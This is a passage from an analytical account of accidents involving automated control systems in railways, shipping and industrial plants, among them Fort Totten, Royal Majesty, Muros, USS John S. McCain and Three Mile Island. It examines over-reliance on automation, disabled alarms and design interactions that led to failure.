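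The faulty block also set off alarms in the control centre, but staff were unlikely to notice them. The centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, most of them from about 100 of Metro's 3,000 circuits. Metro classed them as minor, and the software deleted each one after 60 seconds if nobody responded. Faulty circuits also created more than 1,000 imaginary trains on the screens each week. To clear these, the software removed any train that had gone undetected for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm, so it could also remove a real train.

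A work order for the block had been open since 17 June because the circuit kept switching between occupied and empty, but nobody acted on it before the crash. A maintenance supervisor told investigators that he would want a faulty circuit shut down, but that "the mentality now is move trains."

After the accident, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found stray pulses like those at Fort Totten in 82 of them. In eight, the pulses were strong enough to need correction. The NTSB asked Metro to remove all equipment of that generation and to check its detection records continuously, so that an alert would sound if a train disappeared from them. The original system did not keep track of where trains had been detected earlier. A continuous check can use that history to recognize a lost train, because a real train cannot leave one block without entering another. Uber's software at Tempe had a similar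 gap in its use of earlier detections.

Metro also put all its operators back in manual mode. This gave them more to do but could not fix the train detection. Train 112 would have received the same command to proceed at 55 mph in either mode.

### Shady Grove: operators who were not allowed to take over

Before the NTSB finished its investigation, *Making Automation Work*, in Communications of the ACM, suggested that wet leaves might have caused the Fort Totten crash by creating conditions that the system's programmers had not foreseen. The weather that day was dry. The explanation better fits an earlier accident on the same line, in which slippery rails made the control system ineffective even though it was working as designed.

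On the snowy night of 6 January 1996, Metro train T-111 ran through Shady Grove station, at the end of the Red Line, and hit an empty train parked beyond the platform. The operator died, and the two passengers were unhurt. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111* (1996) traced the accident largely to a decision managers had made seven weeks earlier.

For most of its 20-year history, Metro had let operators drive by hand in bad weather. In November 1995 it banned this except in emergencies, because manual driving seemed to be making wheels slide and develop flat spots. Managers did not wait for the results of engineering tests. Metro recorded 82 flat spots in the six weeks before the ban and 92 in the six weeks after it. Trains also began to overrun platforms more often, 85 times in December alone. The NTSB found no sign that managers had examined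 the figures for flat spots or overruns. The ban also ended the weekly sessions of manual driving that had kept operators in practice.

On the night of the Shady Grove accident, train T-111 overran Twinbrook station by its full length of four cars, and then Rockville by one car. Trains picked up a speed cap from equipment at each platform. Because T-111's front car was outside Rockville station, the train missed the 59 mph cap for the next stretch, and the operator could not see that it had. Without that data, the system defaulted to the highest speed available, 75 mph, whereas a missing command at Fort Totten brought a train to a halt.

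The operator noticed and radioed the control centre at 10:35:30 p.m. The controller told him to stay in automatic mode. About a minute later, the operator reported that the train had reached 75 mph. As it neared Shady Grove, the controller asked whether it had slowed. The operator said it was down to 35 mph, but it was still going more than 50. The controller later said he had not felt it was an emergency in which he could overrule the system and "put my job on the line". A second controller said he had asked several times that evening to let operators drive by hand, and that his superintendent had refused. The superintendent did not remember the requests but said he would have turned them down.

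These people had time to act, which train 112's operator lacked, and they knew the speed was wrong, but they did not know how serious the danger was. The parked train stood 3,422 feet beyond the point where braking began, and in the NTSB's tests on wetted rails, average stopping distances from 75 mph ranged from 3,353 to 4,588 feet. With the same brakes, an operator in manual control could have entered the station more slowly. Under the old bad-weather rule, trains entered stations at no more than 25 mph.

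The NTSB acknowledged that people, rather than the automation, had caused most of Metro's earlier accidents. It still criticised managers for a "total faith in technology" that the system's known limits did not justify. After the crash, Metro capped speeds at 49 mph in bad weather and told staff what to do if a train received a command to go faster.

### The Cambrian line: missing data and a reassuring screen

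Even when the equipment detects every train, a control system can send drivers the wrong speed because its data are incomplete, as happened in October 2017 on the Cambrian line in Wales. Since 2011 the line has used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces trackside signals with instructions on a screen in the driver's cab. Signallers can add temporary speed limits, and several of these slowed trains approaching level crossings to give people enough warning to get across.

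On the evening of 19 October, the signalling computer restarted automatically, and the temporary speed limits did not load. A display still showed them as ready to send to trains, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a summary by Network Rail, which runs the track. The next morning, four trains ran without the limits. One approached a level crossing at 50 mph instead of 19, according to a 2019 report of the same title by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). At that speed, anyone on the crossing would have had less than two-fifths of the intended warning time. Nobody was hurt.

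*Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), an interim report by RAIB, describes how a driver discovered the fault and told the signaller that the speed on his cab display took no account of the temporary limits. According to Modern Railways, these limits had been in place for a long time, so he probably knew where to expect them. If a signaller had imposed a limit for the first time the night before, a driver relying on the display might well not have noticed that it was missing. The signallers had no indication that anything was wrong, and checking their own displays more closely would only have reassured them.

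RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said the pilot scheme had been largely positive, but some incidents, including this one, had been potentially dangerous. The branch recommended that railway companies specify the safety evidence they expect from suppliers and track it throughout a project. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) recorded that the rail regulator had closed two of the investigation's recommendations. RAIB notes that, for the recommendation on suppliers, the regulator cited Network Rail's own report that it had completed the work. Repeating the restart and checking the limits on board a train would provide stronger evidence.

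### Hong Kong: a fault in the standby computer

A common protection against computer failure is a second computer that can take over, but this helps only if the second has the same data as the first. In the early hours of 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's MTR Corporation was testing a new signalling system on its Tsuen Wan line, with no passengers aboard. Two trains entered a crossover, where trains pass from one track to the other, at the same time and collided near Central station. One driver was hurt, and part of the line closed for two days.

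The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department blamed a programming error that the contractor had made while correcting the software (EMSD, 2019). When control passed from the main computer to a standby, the standby failed to establish the data for the crossover. As a result, the automatic protection could not keep the second train out of the crossover (*Train collision probe completed*, 2019). The error took effect only after the switch to the standby, so tests that used the main computer alone would not have revealed it.

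The journalist Denise Tsang reported that MTR attributed the crash to three mistakes by the contractor, Thales, while the government criticised MTR for depending on the contractor too much. The two criticisms are compatible, since Thales wrote the faulty software and MTR sent trains with drivers aboard into a test of it. Testing at night kept passengers out of danger, but simulating the switch to the standby would have been a safer way to find the error. The government barred further tests with moving trains until EMSD had confirmed that the system was safe.

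### Yokohama: a driverless train in the wrong direction

Ten weeks later, a driverless train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama left Shin-Sugita station in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traced the accident to a broken wire.

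The train had one wire that signaled the motors to run outbound and another for inbound. The outbound wire had rubbed against a steel edge until its insulation wore through, and it broke during an outbound trip that evening, at least half an hour before the accident. The train finished that trip with no apparent problem, because the motor controller kept the last direction it had received when neither wire was live. The train then returned to Shin-Sugita normally, using the inbound wire. When it was due to leave outbound again, the outbound wire was dead and the controller still had "inbound" in its memory.

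The station's computer checked the train's direction before sending it off. The equipment on the train that answered this check monitored a different wire, which selected which end of the train was the front. That wire was intact, so at 20:14:41 the equipment replied "outbound". The computer sent the command to depart 14 seconds later, and the train moved off backwards. It took eight seconds to reach 16 mph and hit a buffer designed for impacts at up to 6 mph. The train had no function that could detect this kind of backward movement. The dispatchers had seen no alarm before departure, and a passenger used the train's call button to tell them what had happened.

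A fail-safe design would have stopped the train when both direction signals were lost, just as a track relay drops when its signal disappears. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought it likely that nobody noticed the danger because the railway, the train's manufacturer and the maker of its control equipment had not properly agreed on the design or examined its hazards together.

The direction check in Yokohama had the same weakness as the display on the Cambrian line. Each confirmed that an earlier step had worked, but not that the motors had the right direction or the trains had the right speed limits. At Fort Totten, too, the receiver was responding to pulses from its own equipment rack instead of a signal from the rails. In all three cases, more vigilant control room staff could have done little, because the indications they relied on were wrong. It would be safer to measure the result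 itself, for example by comparing the wheels' direction with the direction ordered, and to stop the train if they differ.

### Chase, Maryland: a silenced warning

People can also defeat equipment that gives them correct information. On 4 January 1987, three coupled Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and onto the main line in front of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at more than 100 mph. The collision killed 16 people.

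The Conrail engineer had signals beside the track and a display in his cab that repeated them. A whistle in the cab was supposed to sound when the signals became more restrictive, but someone had muffled it with tape. The engineer and his brakeman had been smoking marijuana. Unlike train 112's operator, they had accurate warnings and enough distance to stop.

The whistle was only a warning, because the locomotives had no equipment to apply the brakes if the crew ignored it. The NTSB blamed the engineer's impairment, but it also faulted the Federal Railroad Administration and Amtrak for not requiring automatic backup devices on every train on that route, and Conrail for not using them. Automatic braking of the kind that failed at Fort Totten would very probably have prevented the crash at Chase. Railways therefore have more to gain from testing the detectors, data and standby computers it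 relies on, under the conditions in which they might fail, than from removing it.

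## Maritime investigations: position displays, electronic charts and steering controls

Railways locate trains with equipment beside the track, but a ship's position has to be worked out on board. Officers used to do this by hand. On most large ships a satellite receiver now does it continuously, and the officer on watch mainly checks the result.

### How a ship's instruments depend on one another

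A GPS receiver calculates the ship's latitude and longitude from satellite signals. A gyrocompass measures its heading, and a speed log measures its speed. The autopilot can use all three to follow a planned route, steering slightly to one side to offset wind and current. The radar detects echoes from land, buoys and other ships, and it can draw the planned route on the same screen, using the GPS position to place it. On newer ships, an electronic chart system (ECDIS) shows the ship moving along its route and can sound an alarm when shallow water lies ahead.

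An error in the GPS position therefore affects the autopilot, the radar map and the chart alike, so the three still agree with one another. To catch it, the officer needs independent evidence, such as radar echoes, the depth of water under the keel, lights and buoys visible from the bridge, or a second positioning system that uses different signals.

### Royal Majesty: the loose cable

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

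The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable. The cable lay loose across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. Within an hour of departure, it had pulled far enough out of its connector to interrupt the signal, which stopped permanently about twenty minutes later. Investigators could not determine what had pulled the cable.

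The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the last known one, the heading and the speed. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, had designed it in the 1980s, when such a fallback was useful because the GPS network was incomplete. The receiver signalled the switch with a one-second burst of chirps and the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It was in the chart room, behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably could not hear the chirps. The installer had not used the receiver's connection for a louder external alarm.

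The dead reckoning did not account for the wind, which blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots and pushed the ship towards the shoals. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, or about half a knot, which nobody would feel on a ship doing 14 knots or more.

### Why the track looked right

To guard against bad GPS data, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log. They matched almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound.

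The receiver also labelled its data as invalid. STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that label, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blanks. The industry's data standard did not settle which method was correct. As with the driverless train in Yokohama, each company's equipment worked as its designers intended, and the fault arose from combining them. The NTSB thought that a systematic study of how the combined system could fail, a routine step in aerospace design, would probably have revealed the fault.

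The autopilot then steered to keep the estimated position on the planned line. The radar map displayed the same estimate, so it showed the ship on course however far it had drifted. The master (the captain) also made his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. These plots were not a separate check because the officers copied the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. Each time, the receiver's small screen also showed "SOL" and "DR". The officers later testified that they knew what the abbreviations meant but had not seen them. Bainbridge's warning about log-keeping applies here, since they would have had to miss the abbreviations more than thirty times between them.

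Past experience also misled the officers. GPS reception had sometimes been poor near port, and then the map jumped about and the loud alarm usually sounded, so they came to treat a silent alarm as proof of good data. Wiener and Curry had warned of this habit in 1980, predicting that crews would rely on a backup warning instead of the instrument it was meant to back up.

### The evidence outside the window

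During the last four hours, the officers had several chances to discover the error without using GPS. They expected two buoys, BA and BB, which mark the shipping lanes to Boston.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 7:20 p.m. | A radar echo appears where the BA buoy should be | The chief officer accepts it as BA; glare from the low sun keeps him from seeing it |
| About 8:30 p.m. | A lookout reports a yellow light to the left | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledges it and does nothing |
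| Soon afterwards | Lookouts report several high red lights to the left | The same |
| By 9:45 p.m. | The BB buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| After 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledges it and does nothing |
| 10:20 p.m. | The ship veers sharply | The second officer switches to manual steering, five minutes before the grounding |

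The first mistake was partly bad luck. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from BA and happened to appear at the right time and in the right direction. The later mistakes are harder to excuse. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, and ships in the Boston lanes cannot normally see them. The radar would have shown the island if the second officer had increased its range from 6 miles to 12.

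To explain his false report about BB, he testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. His testimony is more direct evidence of over-reliance than the drivers' gaze in the Ford crashes. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

Two other checks were available. The ship's Loran-C receiver, which finds its position from radio stations on land, was working properly. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found a difference of about a mile. But if the ship had drifted steadily, it would by then have been around 14 miles off course, and the board concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking. The other check was the depth alarm. Officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still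 at zero, the setting for harbours. The board thought that an alarm set to 3 metres might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The finding of probable cause listed over-reliance on automation, the design of the bridge system, the cruise line's training and the second officer's failure to act. The officers had learned the system on the job and were not tested on it afterward. Training might have taught them that the loud alarm could not detect this kind of failure, which was more important than knowing what "DR" stood for. One grounding can't show whether the same people would have kept a better watch without an autopilot; that takes an experiment, such as a later one with deck cadets.

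STN Atlas had warned in its manual that if the system performed faultlessly, the navigator might lose interest in overseeing it, and suggested that the next step was to automate the supervision as well. The NTSB asked for a version of this, in which bridge systems would compare several independent receivers and sound alarms that continue until someone silences them.

### Muros: a route across a sandbank

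The cargo ship Muros grounded off Norfolk at 2:48 a.m. on 3 December 2016, although its display, unlike the Royal Majesty's, was correct. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reconstructed the accident in its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017).

Muros was carrying fertiliser from Teesport in England to Rochefort in France and navigated by ECDIS, with no paper charts. When the second officer came on watch just before midnight, the master told her to change the route to a shorter one he knew better. She used the mouse to drag several points of the old route to the west. The change took a few minutes, and the new route ran over Haisborough Sand, where the water was too shallow for the ship.

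She checked the new route by eye, starting from its southern end. Near a bank called Cross Sand, the route seemed to pass close to shallow water. She zoomed in, and a more detailed chart, drawn at a scale of 1:90,000 instead of 1:700,000, showed more than a mile of clearance. The route was unsafe at Haisborough Sand, but the zoomed-out view there looked much the same as at Cross Sand, so she assumed the clearance was similar and did not zoom in again.

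When she saved the route, the ECDIS automatically checked it against charted hazards and listed more than 3,000 warnings, including the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. The check covered the entire voyage from berth to berth, so she assumed that most of the warnings came from the harbour approaches and closed the list. She could have checked each leg separately, but she did not normally use the function because so many of its warnings were trivial. The ship's procedures required the master to approve every plan, but he had left the bridge, possibly to go to bed, and neither of them seems to have considered calling him back.

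The next safeguard should have been the guard zone, an area ahead of the ship that the ECDIS checks for shallow water. On Muros it was set to cover the next ten minutes of travel, but it was switched off. The alarm's sound had also been turned off, through software that normally only service engineers use. The settings were locked with a password that the officers reportedly did not know. MAIB could not find out who had done this or when, but the crew liked having the alarm silent.

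The investigators' simulations also showed that the alarm sounded only if the "safety depth" setting was at least as deep as the "safety contour", the line that separates safe water from unsafe. On Muros the safety depth was 7 metres and the safety contour 8.5, so switching the guard zone back on would probably not have triggered the alarm. The manual told users to avoid this combination, but the software accepted it. MAIB tried four other manufacturers' systems and found that some did not allow the combination and some did not let users turn the guard zone off.

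### How much the alarms would have helped

Muros crossed into the shallow-water zone at about 2:18 a.m., so a working alarm should have sounded at least half an hour before the ship stopped. It is less clear why the second officer did not act without one. The master's rule was to keep out of blue areas, and she could see clearly from her chair that the screen showed the ship heading into one. At 2:20 a.m. she noticed that the ship had slowed for no obvious reason, but she took no action.

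MAIB suggested that the time of day, a comfortable chair and two uneventful hours had left her barely alert, and that she may have dozed off at times. Over-reliance is therefore only part of the explanation. She trusted a line she had drawn herself, but the crew's neglect of the automatic checks was disuse, and the many trivial warnings had contributed to it.

Similar groundings had happened before Muros. In 2008 the CFL Performer grounded on the same sandbank after an officer changed the route on the ECDIS, whose guard zone had not been set. In 2013 the tanker Ovit, which had the same model of ECDIS as Muros, grounded in the Dover Strait. The ECDIS's audible alarm was not working, and the officer on watch took 19 minutes to realise the ship was aground. A year later the ferry Commodore Clipper struck a rock off Guernsey. Its owner had let crews across the fleet silence the ECDIS alarms because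 they were constant and distracting.

None of the CFL Performer's officers had been trained to use ECDIS, but ships with trained officers have also run aground. By 2016 the officers of Muros had taken both a general course and one on their own system, and the second officer was familiar with its menus. The crew of the cargo ship Kaami had also had both kinds of training when the ship ran onto a shoal off western Scotland in March 2020, despite a spoken warning from a fishing boat. In *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021), MAIB found that the training had not given them the skills to use the ECDIS safely. These cases show that a certificate is weak evidence of competence. They don't show that training is useless, because investigators rarely see the ships on which it worked.

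MAIB's earlier investigations had concentrated on whether officers could use ECDIS. After Muros, it suspected that manufacturers had designed the first systems mainly to meet the regulations, with too little thought for the people who would use them. It made no recommendations and instead began studying with its Danish counterpart how officers use ECDIS in practice.

### Watch alarms

Some ships also carry a watchkeeper alarm, which sounds unless somebody on the bridge presses a button every few minutes. It can be wired to switch on with the autopilot. The alarm on Muros was working, at three-minute intervals, but the lookout was nearer the button and routinely pressed it. The alarm therefore showed only that someone on the bridge was awake, not necessarily the officer navigating the ship.

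Just after midnight on 6 June 2025, the prawn trawler Crystal Stream struck an underwater obstruction in Loch Fyne, Scotland, with the skipper alone on watch. He ran it ashore on purpose and the crew took to a liferaft. The boat was a total loss. *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026), a summary from the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, reports MAIB's finding that the watch alarm was not connected to the autopilot and was not operating. The skipper was very probably exhausted after his week's schedule. An alarm might have woken him if he was asleep, but it would have done little for his judgement if he was awake and tired. MAIB recommended managing fatigue across the owner's fleet and issued a safety flyer to the wider industry, *Is your watch alarm operational?* (2026).

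### John S. McCain: who had the steering?

In the groundings above, people were slow to intervene. The 14 people on the bridge of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain acted at once, but they misunderstood what the controls were doing. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait when the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The steering was working the whole time, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

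The automation was a touch-screen control system, not an autopilot. The Navy had installed it so that fewer sailors could steer the ship, according to Longreads' *On Course for Certain Disaster* (2019). Sailors could steer from several stations, and the system determined which station had control.

At 5:19 a.m. the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both the steering and the engines, and ordered a second sailor to take over the engines from the next console, called the lee helm. During the transfer, at 5:20:39, steering control also shifted to the lee helm unintentionally, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*. The system was in a backup manual mode, which lacked a safeguard against one station taking the steering from another by accident.

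The helmsman had been holding the rudder a few degrees to the right to counter the current. When he lost control of it, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to swing left. Two further confusions made the turn worse:

- The transfer had also unlinked the throttles of the two propellers. When the order came to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm pulled back one throttle and slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept turning at 87 revolutions a minute against the left one's 44, and pushed the ship further round.
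- Sailors at a backup station in the stern then took the steering. Their controls already showed 33 degrees of left rudder, Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains, so the rudder swung hard left.

Steering control passed back and forth between the bridge and the stern for 26 seconds. The bridge crew finally turned the rudder to the right less than a minute before the collision.

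The McCain's crew was confused about which station was in control and whether the throttles were linked, a case of mode confusion, as in the Everglades crash. They had more than three minutes to resolve it. A large red button on the console would have returned the steering to the helmsman, but the crew thought it sent control to the stern, and nobody pressed it. The NTSB found that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision (findings reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*).

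The investigators differed mainly in which causes they emphasized. The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures, as the probable cause. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely. Journalists at ProPublica put more weight on the design. They built a 3D replica of the consoles and concluded in *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* that it was easy to miss which station was steering and whether the engines were linked. The Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split control of steering and engines between two stations in backup mode, and did not mention the button that linked the throttles.

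The replica can show that a setting was easy to miss, but not how often rested, well-trained sailors would miss it. This crew was neither rested nor well trained. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day. The sailor at the lee helm said he had not slept at all the night before, and he was on loan from a cruiser with very different controls.

The NTSB asked the Navy to keep such ships in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, because those modes had the missing safeguard against accidental transfers of control. This is compatible with the Navy's announced plan to replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. A pair of physical levers shows at a glance whether both engines have the same order.

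### Vessels with nobody aboard

Mariners must keep a proper lookout at all times. An uncrewed vessel relies on sensors or someone ashore for this, and the first official investigations suggest that neither can fully replace a lookout on board yet.

On 19 September 2025 the Iceni Legend, which was taking technicians to a wind turbine off Suffolk, collided with X18, an uncrewed survey craft 4.6 metres long. X18 sank, but the six people on the Iceni Legend were unhurt. In its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), MAIB gave no causes and said only that it had considered the conditions, the rules for craft like X18, and whether the two vessels could detect and communicate with each other.

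American investigators have published more about two collisions in August 2024. In Baltimore, a 16-foot autonomous boat hit a rowing boat, whose rower jumped into the river just in time. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the autonomous boat's anti-collision system to be off, and a smaller crew than usual was watching from another vessel. Uber had also turned off an anti-collision system and reduced the crew before the Tempe crash.

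Three days later, on Lake Erie, a 45-foot pleasure boat ran over an uncrewed research vessel owned by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for weather and oceans. One person had a minor injury. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, summarises the board's findings, released on 27 October 2026. The research vessel was nearly 16 feet long, but only about a foot of its hull showed above the water. Pleasure boats' radar was unlikely to detect it, and it had no horn.

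The vessel was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it returned to a set point whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. In this mode it could not assess traffic or move out of the way of other boats. A remote pilot was monitoring it from shore, but too passively for the conditions, and the NTSB concluded that the vessel effectively had no proper lookout. Closer monitoring might have helped, but the pleasure boat's driver also needed a fair chance of seeing the vessel.

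The board asked the US Coast Guard to set national standards for how visible uncrewed vessels must be and how they avoid collisions, since none existed. It also asked NOAA to match remote monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself in its current mode and waters. A vessel that holds its position automatically but cannot avoid traffic needs a person watching the traffic all the time.

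## Industrial investigations: alarms, control software and robots

Unlike a ship's officer, who can check an instrument by looking out of the window, operators in the control room of a refinery or nuclear power station usually cannot see the process they are running. They depend on sensors and screens for almost everything they know about it.

### How a plant is controlled

Most automatic control in industry consists of loops. The University of Michigan's *Process Control* (2021) uses the example of a chemical reactor cooled by water flowing through a jacket around it. A sensor measures the temperature inside, and a controller compares it with the intended value and adjusts the water valve. In normal running, 330 kilograms of water an hour keep the reactor at 460 kelvin, or about 187°C. If the incoming chemicals are hotter than usual, the reactor starts to warm up, and the controller lets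 in more water until the temperature comes down again. A large plant has hundreds of such loops, and a change in one often disturbs others.

Control loops deal with ordinary disturbances. For dangerous ones, a plant also has automatic shutdowns, called trips. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the trip stops the process, for example by cutting off the feed.

The operators start and stop the plant, choose the target values and respond to alarms. They also have to work out what is wrong when the control loops cannot keep the plant at those values, which is the part of the job Bainbridge thought automation made harder.

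### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The steam generators normally carried heat away from the reactor. Within two seconds the safety system shut down the turbine, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The water around the reactor core grew hotter and expanded. At 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and within seconds the reactor shut down automatically. All these responses were correct, but the core still needed water because radioactive decay goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down.

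The relief valve should have closed about ten seconds after it opened. The control system cut the electric power that held it open, but the valve stuck. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the power was on, not the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for the next 2 hours and 20 minutes.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it was giving him no useful information.

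After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and forced in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators soon switched one pump off and cut the other back to a small fraction of its flow. This decision ruined the reactor, but it followed from their training and from what they could see. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit in which a cushion of steam absorbs changes in pressure. They had learned never to let this tank fill up, because without the steam a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. When its level rose fast, they concluded that the circuit held too much water.

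The level gauge was accurate, but the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so water rose towards the leak while steam formed elsewhere in the circuit. The pressuriser could therefore fill while the reactor emptied, and the operators' training had not covered this.

The operators had some evidence against their theory that the circuit was overfull. The pressure was falling, which did not fit. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, though they discounted this because the valve had been leaking for weeks. A gauge for the tank that collected the escaping water was on the back of the control panel, out of sight from their usual positions. Someone closed a second valve in the same line at 6:22 a.m., but by then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), a summary for chemical engineers, lists no deaths or injuries and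 a cost of $973 million in 2012 prices.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that equipment failures started the accident and that operators' mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. It blamed those mistakes largely on deficient training. The core would very probably have survived if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. The automatic control of these pumps was the most important automation in the accident, and it was working, but the operators overrode it because of misleading indications elsewhere in the control room.

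The industry had already had a warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency water as the pressuriser filled. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, and an engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same events at full power could uncover the core. Neither organisation told other plants what their operators should do. Engineers at the Washington Metro likewise understood the near miss at Rosslyn, but their findings did not reach the staff who needed them.

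### Kletz's reactor: an accident with no broken part

The valve at Three Mile Island was broken, but the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described a smaller accident in which every part worked. The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson made it a central example of her theory and retells it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

A computer controlled a reactor that made chemicals in batches. It added the catalyst that started the reaction and set the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which removed heat by turning vapour from the reactor back into liquid. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer was to leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm.

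One day a sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. It had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, its relief valve opened, and its contents escaped into the air.

The instruction to hold the controls still would be cautious for a process in a steady state, because it gives the operators time to investigate. But a batch reaction changes from minute to minute, and the right amount of cooling water at one moment may be far too little at the next. Whoever wrote the instruction was probably thinking of a steady process. The driverless train in Yokohama had a similar fault, because its motor controller kept the last direction it had received.

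More reliable parts would not have helped, because the sensor, the computer and the valve all worked as designed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and she argues that engineers should look for such accidents by asking which conditions must always hold. Control's *Lessons from Texas City* summarises her rule for this plant, that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst goes into the reactor. The designers must then ensure that no combination of commands can break that rule. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018), she writes that safety becomes "a control problem rather than a reliability problem".

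Leveson criticizes the habit of explaining an accident as a chain of events, each with its own remedy. She and Stephanopoulos illustrate it with a diagram of a tank rupture that puts a standard engineering fix beside each event. They object that such diagrams oversimplify the causes. For Kletz's reactor, the chain would begin with low oil in a gearbox, and an engineer who followed it might fit a better gearbox but leave the dangerous instruction in place.

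Whether the specification counts as something that failed is partly a dispute about words, since Leveson agrees that it was wrong. The difference matters in practice because methods that list how each part might break will not find a wrong instruction that works exactly as written. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot are further evidence that such accidents happen. The trade magazine "Control" quotes a stronger claim by Leveson: "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." A few cases cannot establish a trend, and most of the accidents in this section involved at least one part that had broken or was badly maintained.

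### Shutdown systems that work independently

The usual protection against errors in control software is a separate shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves. It has one simple job and does not depend on the computer that runs the plant. On Kletz's reactor, an interlock could have measured the cooling water directly and blocked the catalyst until the flow was high enough for the whole reaction. It would have had to check the water before the catalyst went in, because a later check could not have prevented the reaction from starting.

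Automatic safety systems are not always fully independent of their operators. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started automatically, but the operators could switch them off. Designers can make such a system harder to override, but this is a disadvantage when the automation is wrong, as it was at Shady Grove, where managers had forbidden train operators to drive manually. A more modest remedy is to give operators better information. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves.

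A shutdown system that disconnects one machine to protect it may also increase the strain on the machines still connected. On an electricity grid, this effect can repeat thousands of times.

### The Iberian blackout: protection that spread the failure

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. A 49-member expert panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The panel found many interacting causes rather than a single one (ENTSO-E, 2026), and several involved automatic equipment.

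Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the part of the power that moves back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less electricity is flowing.

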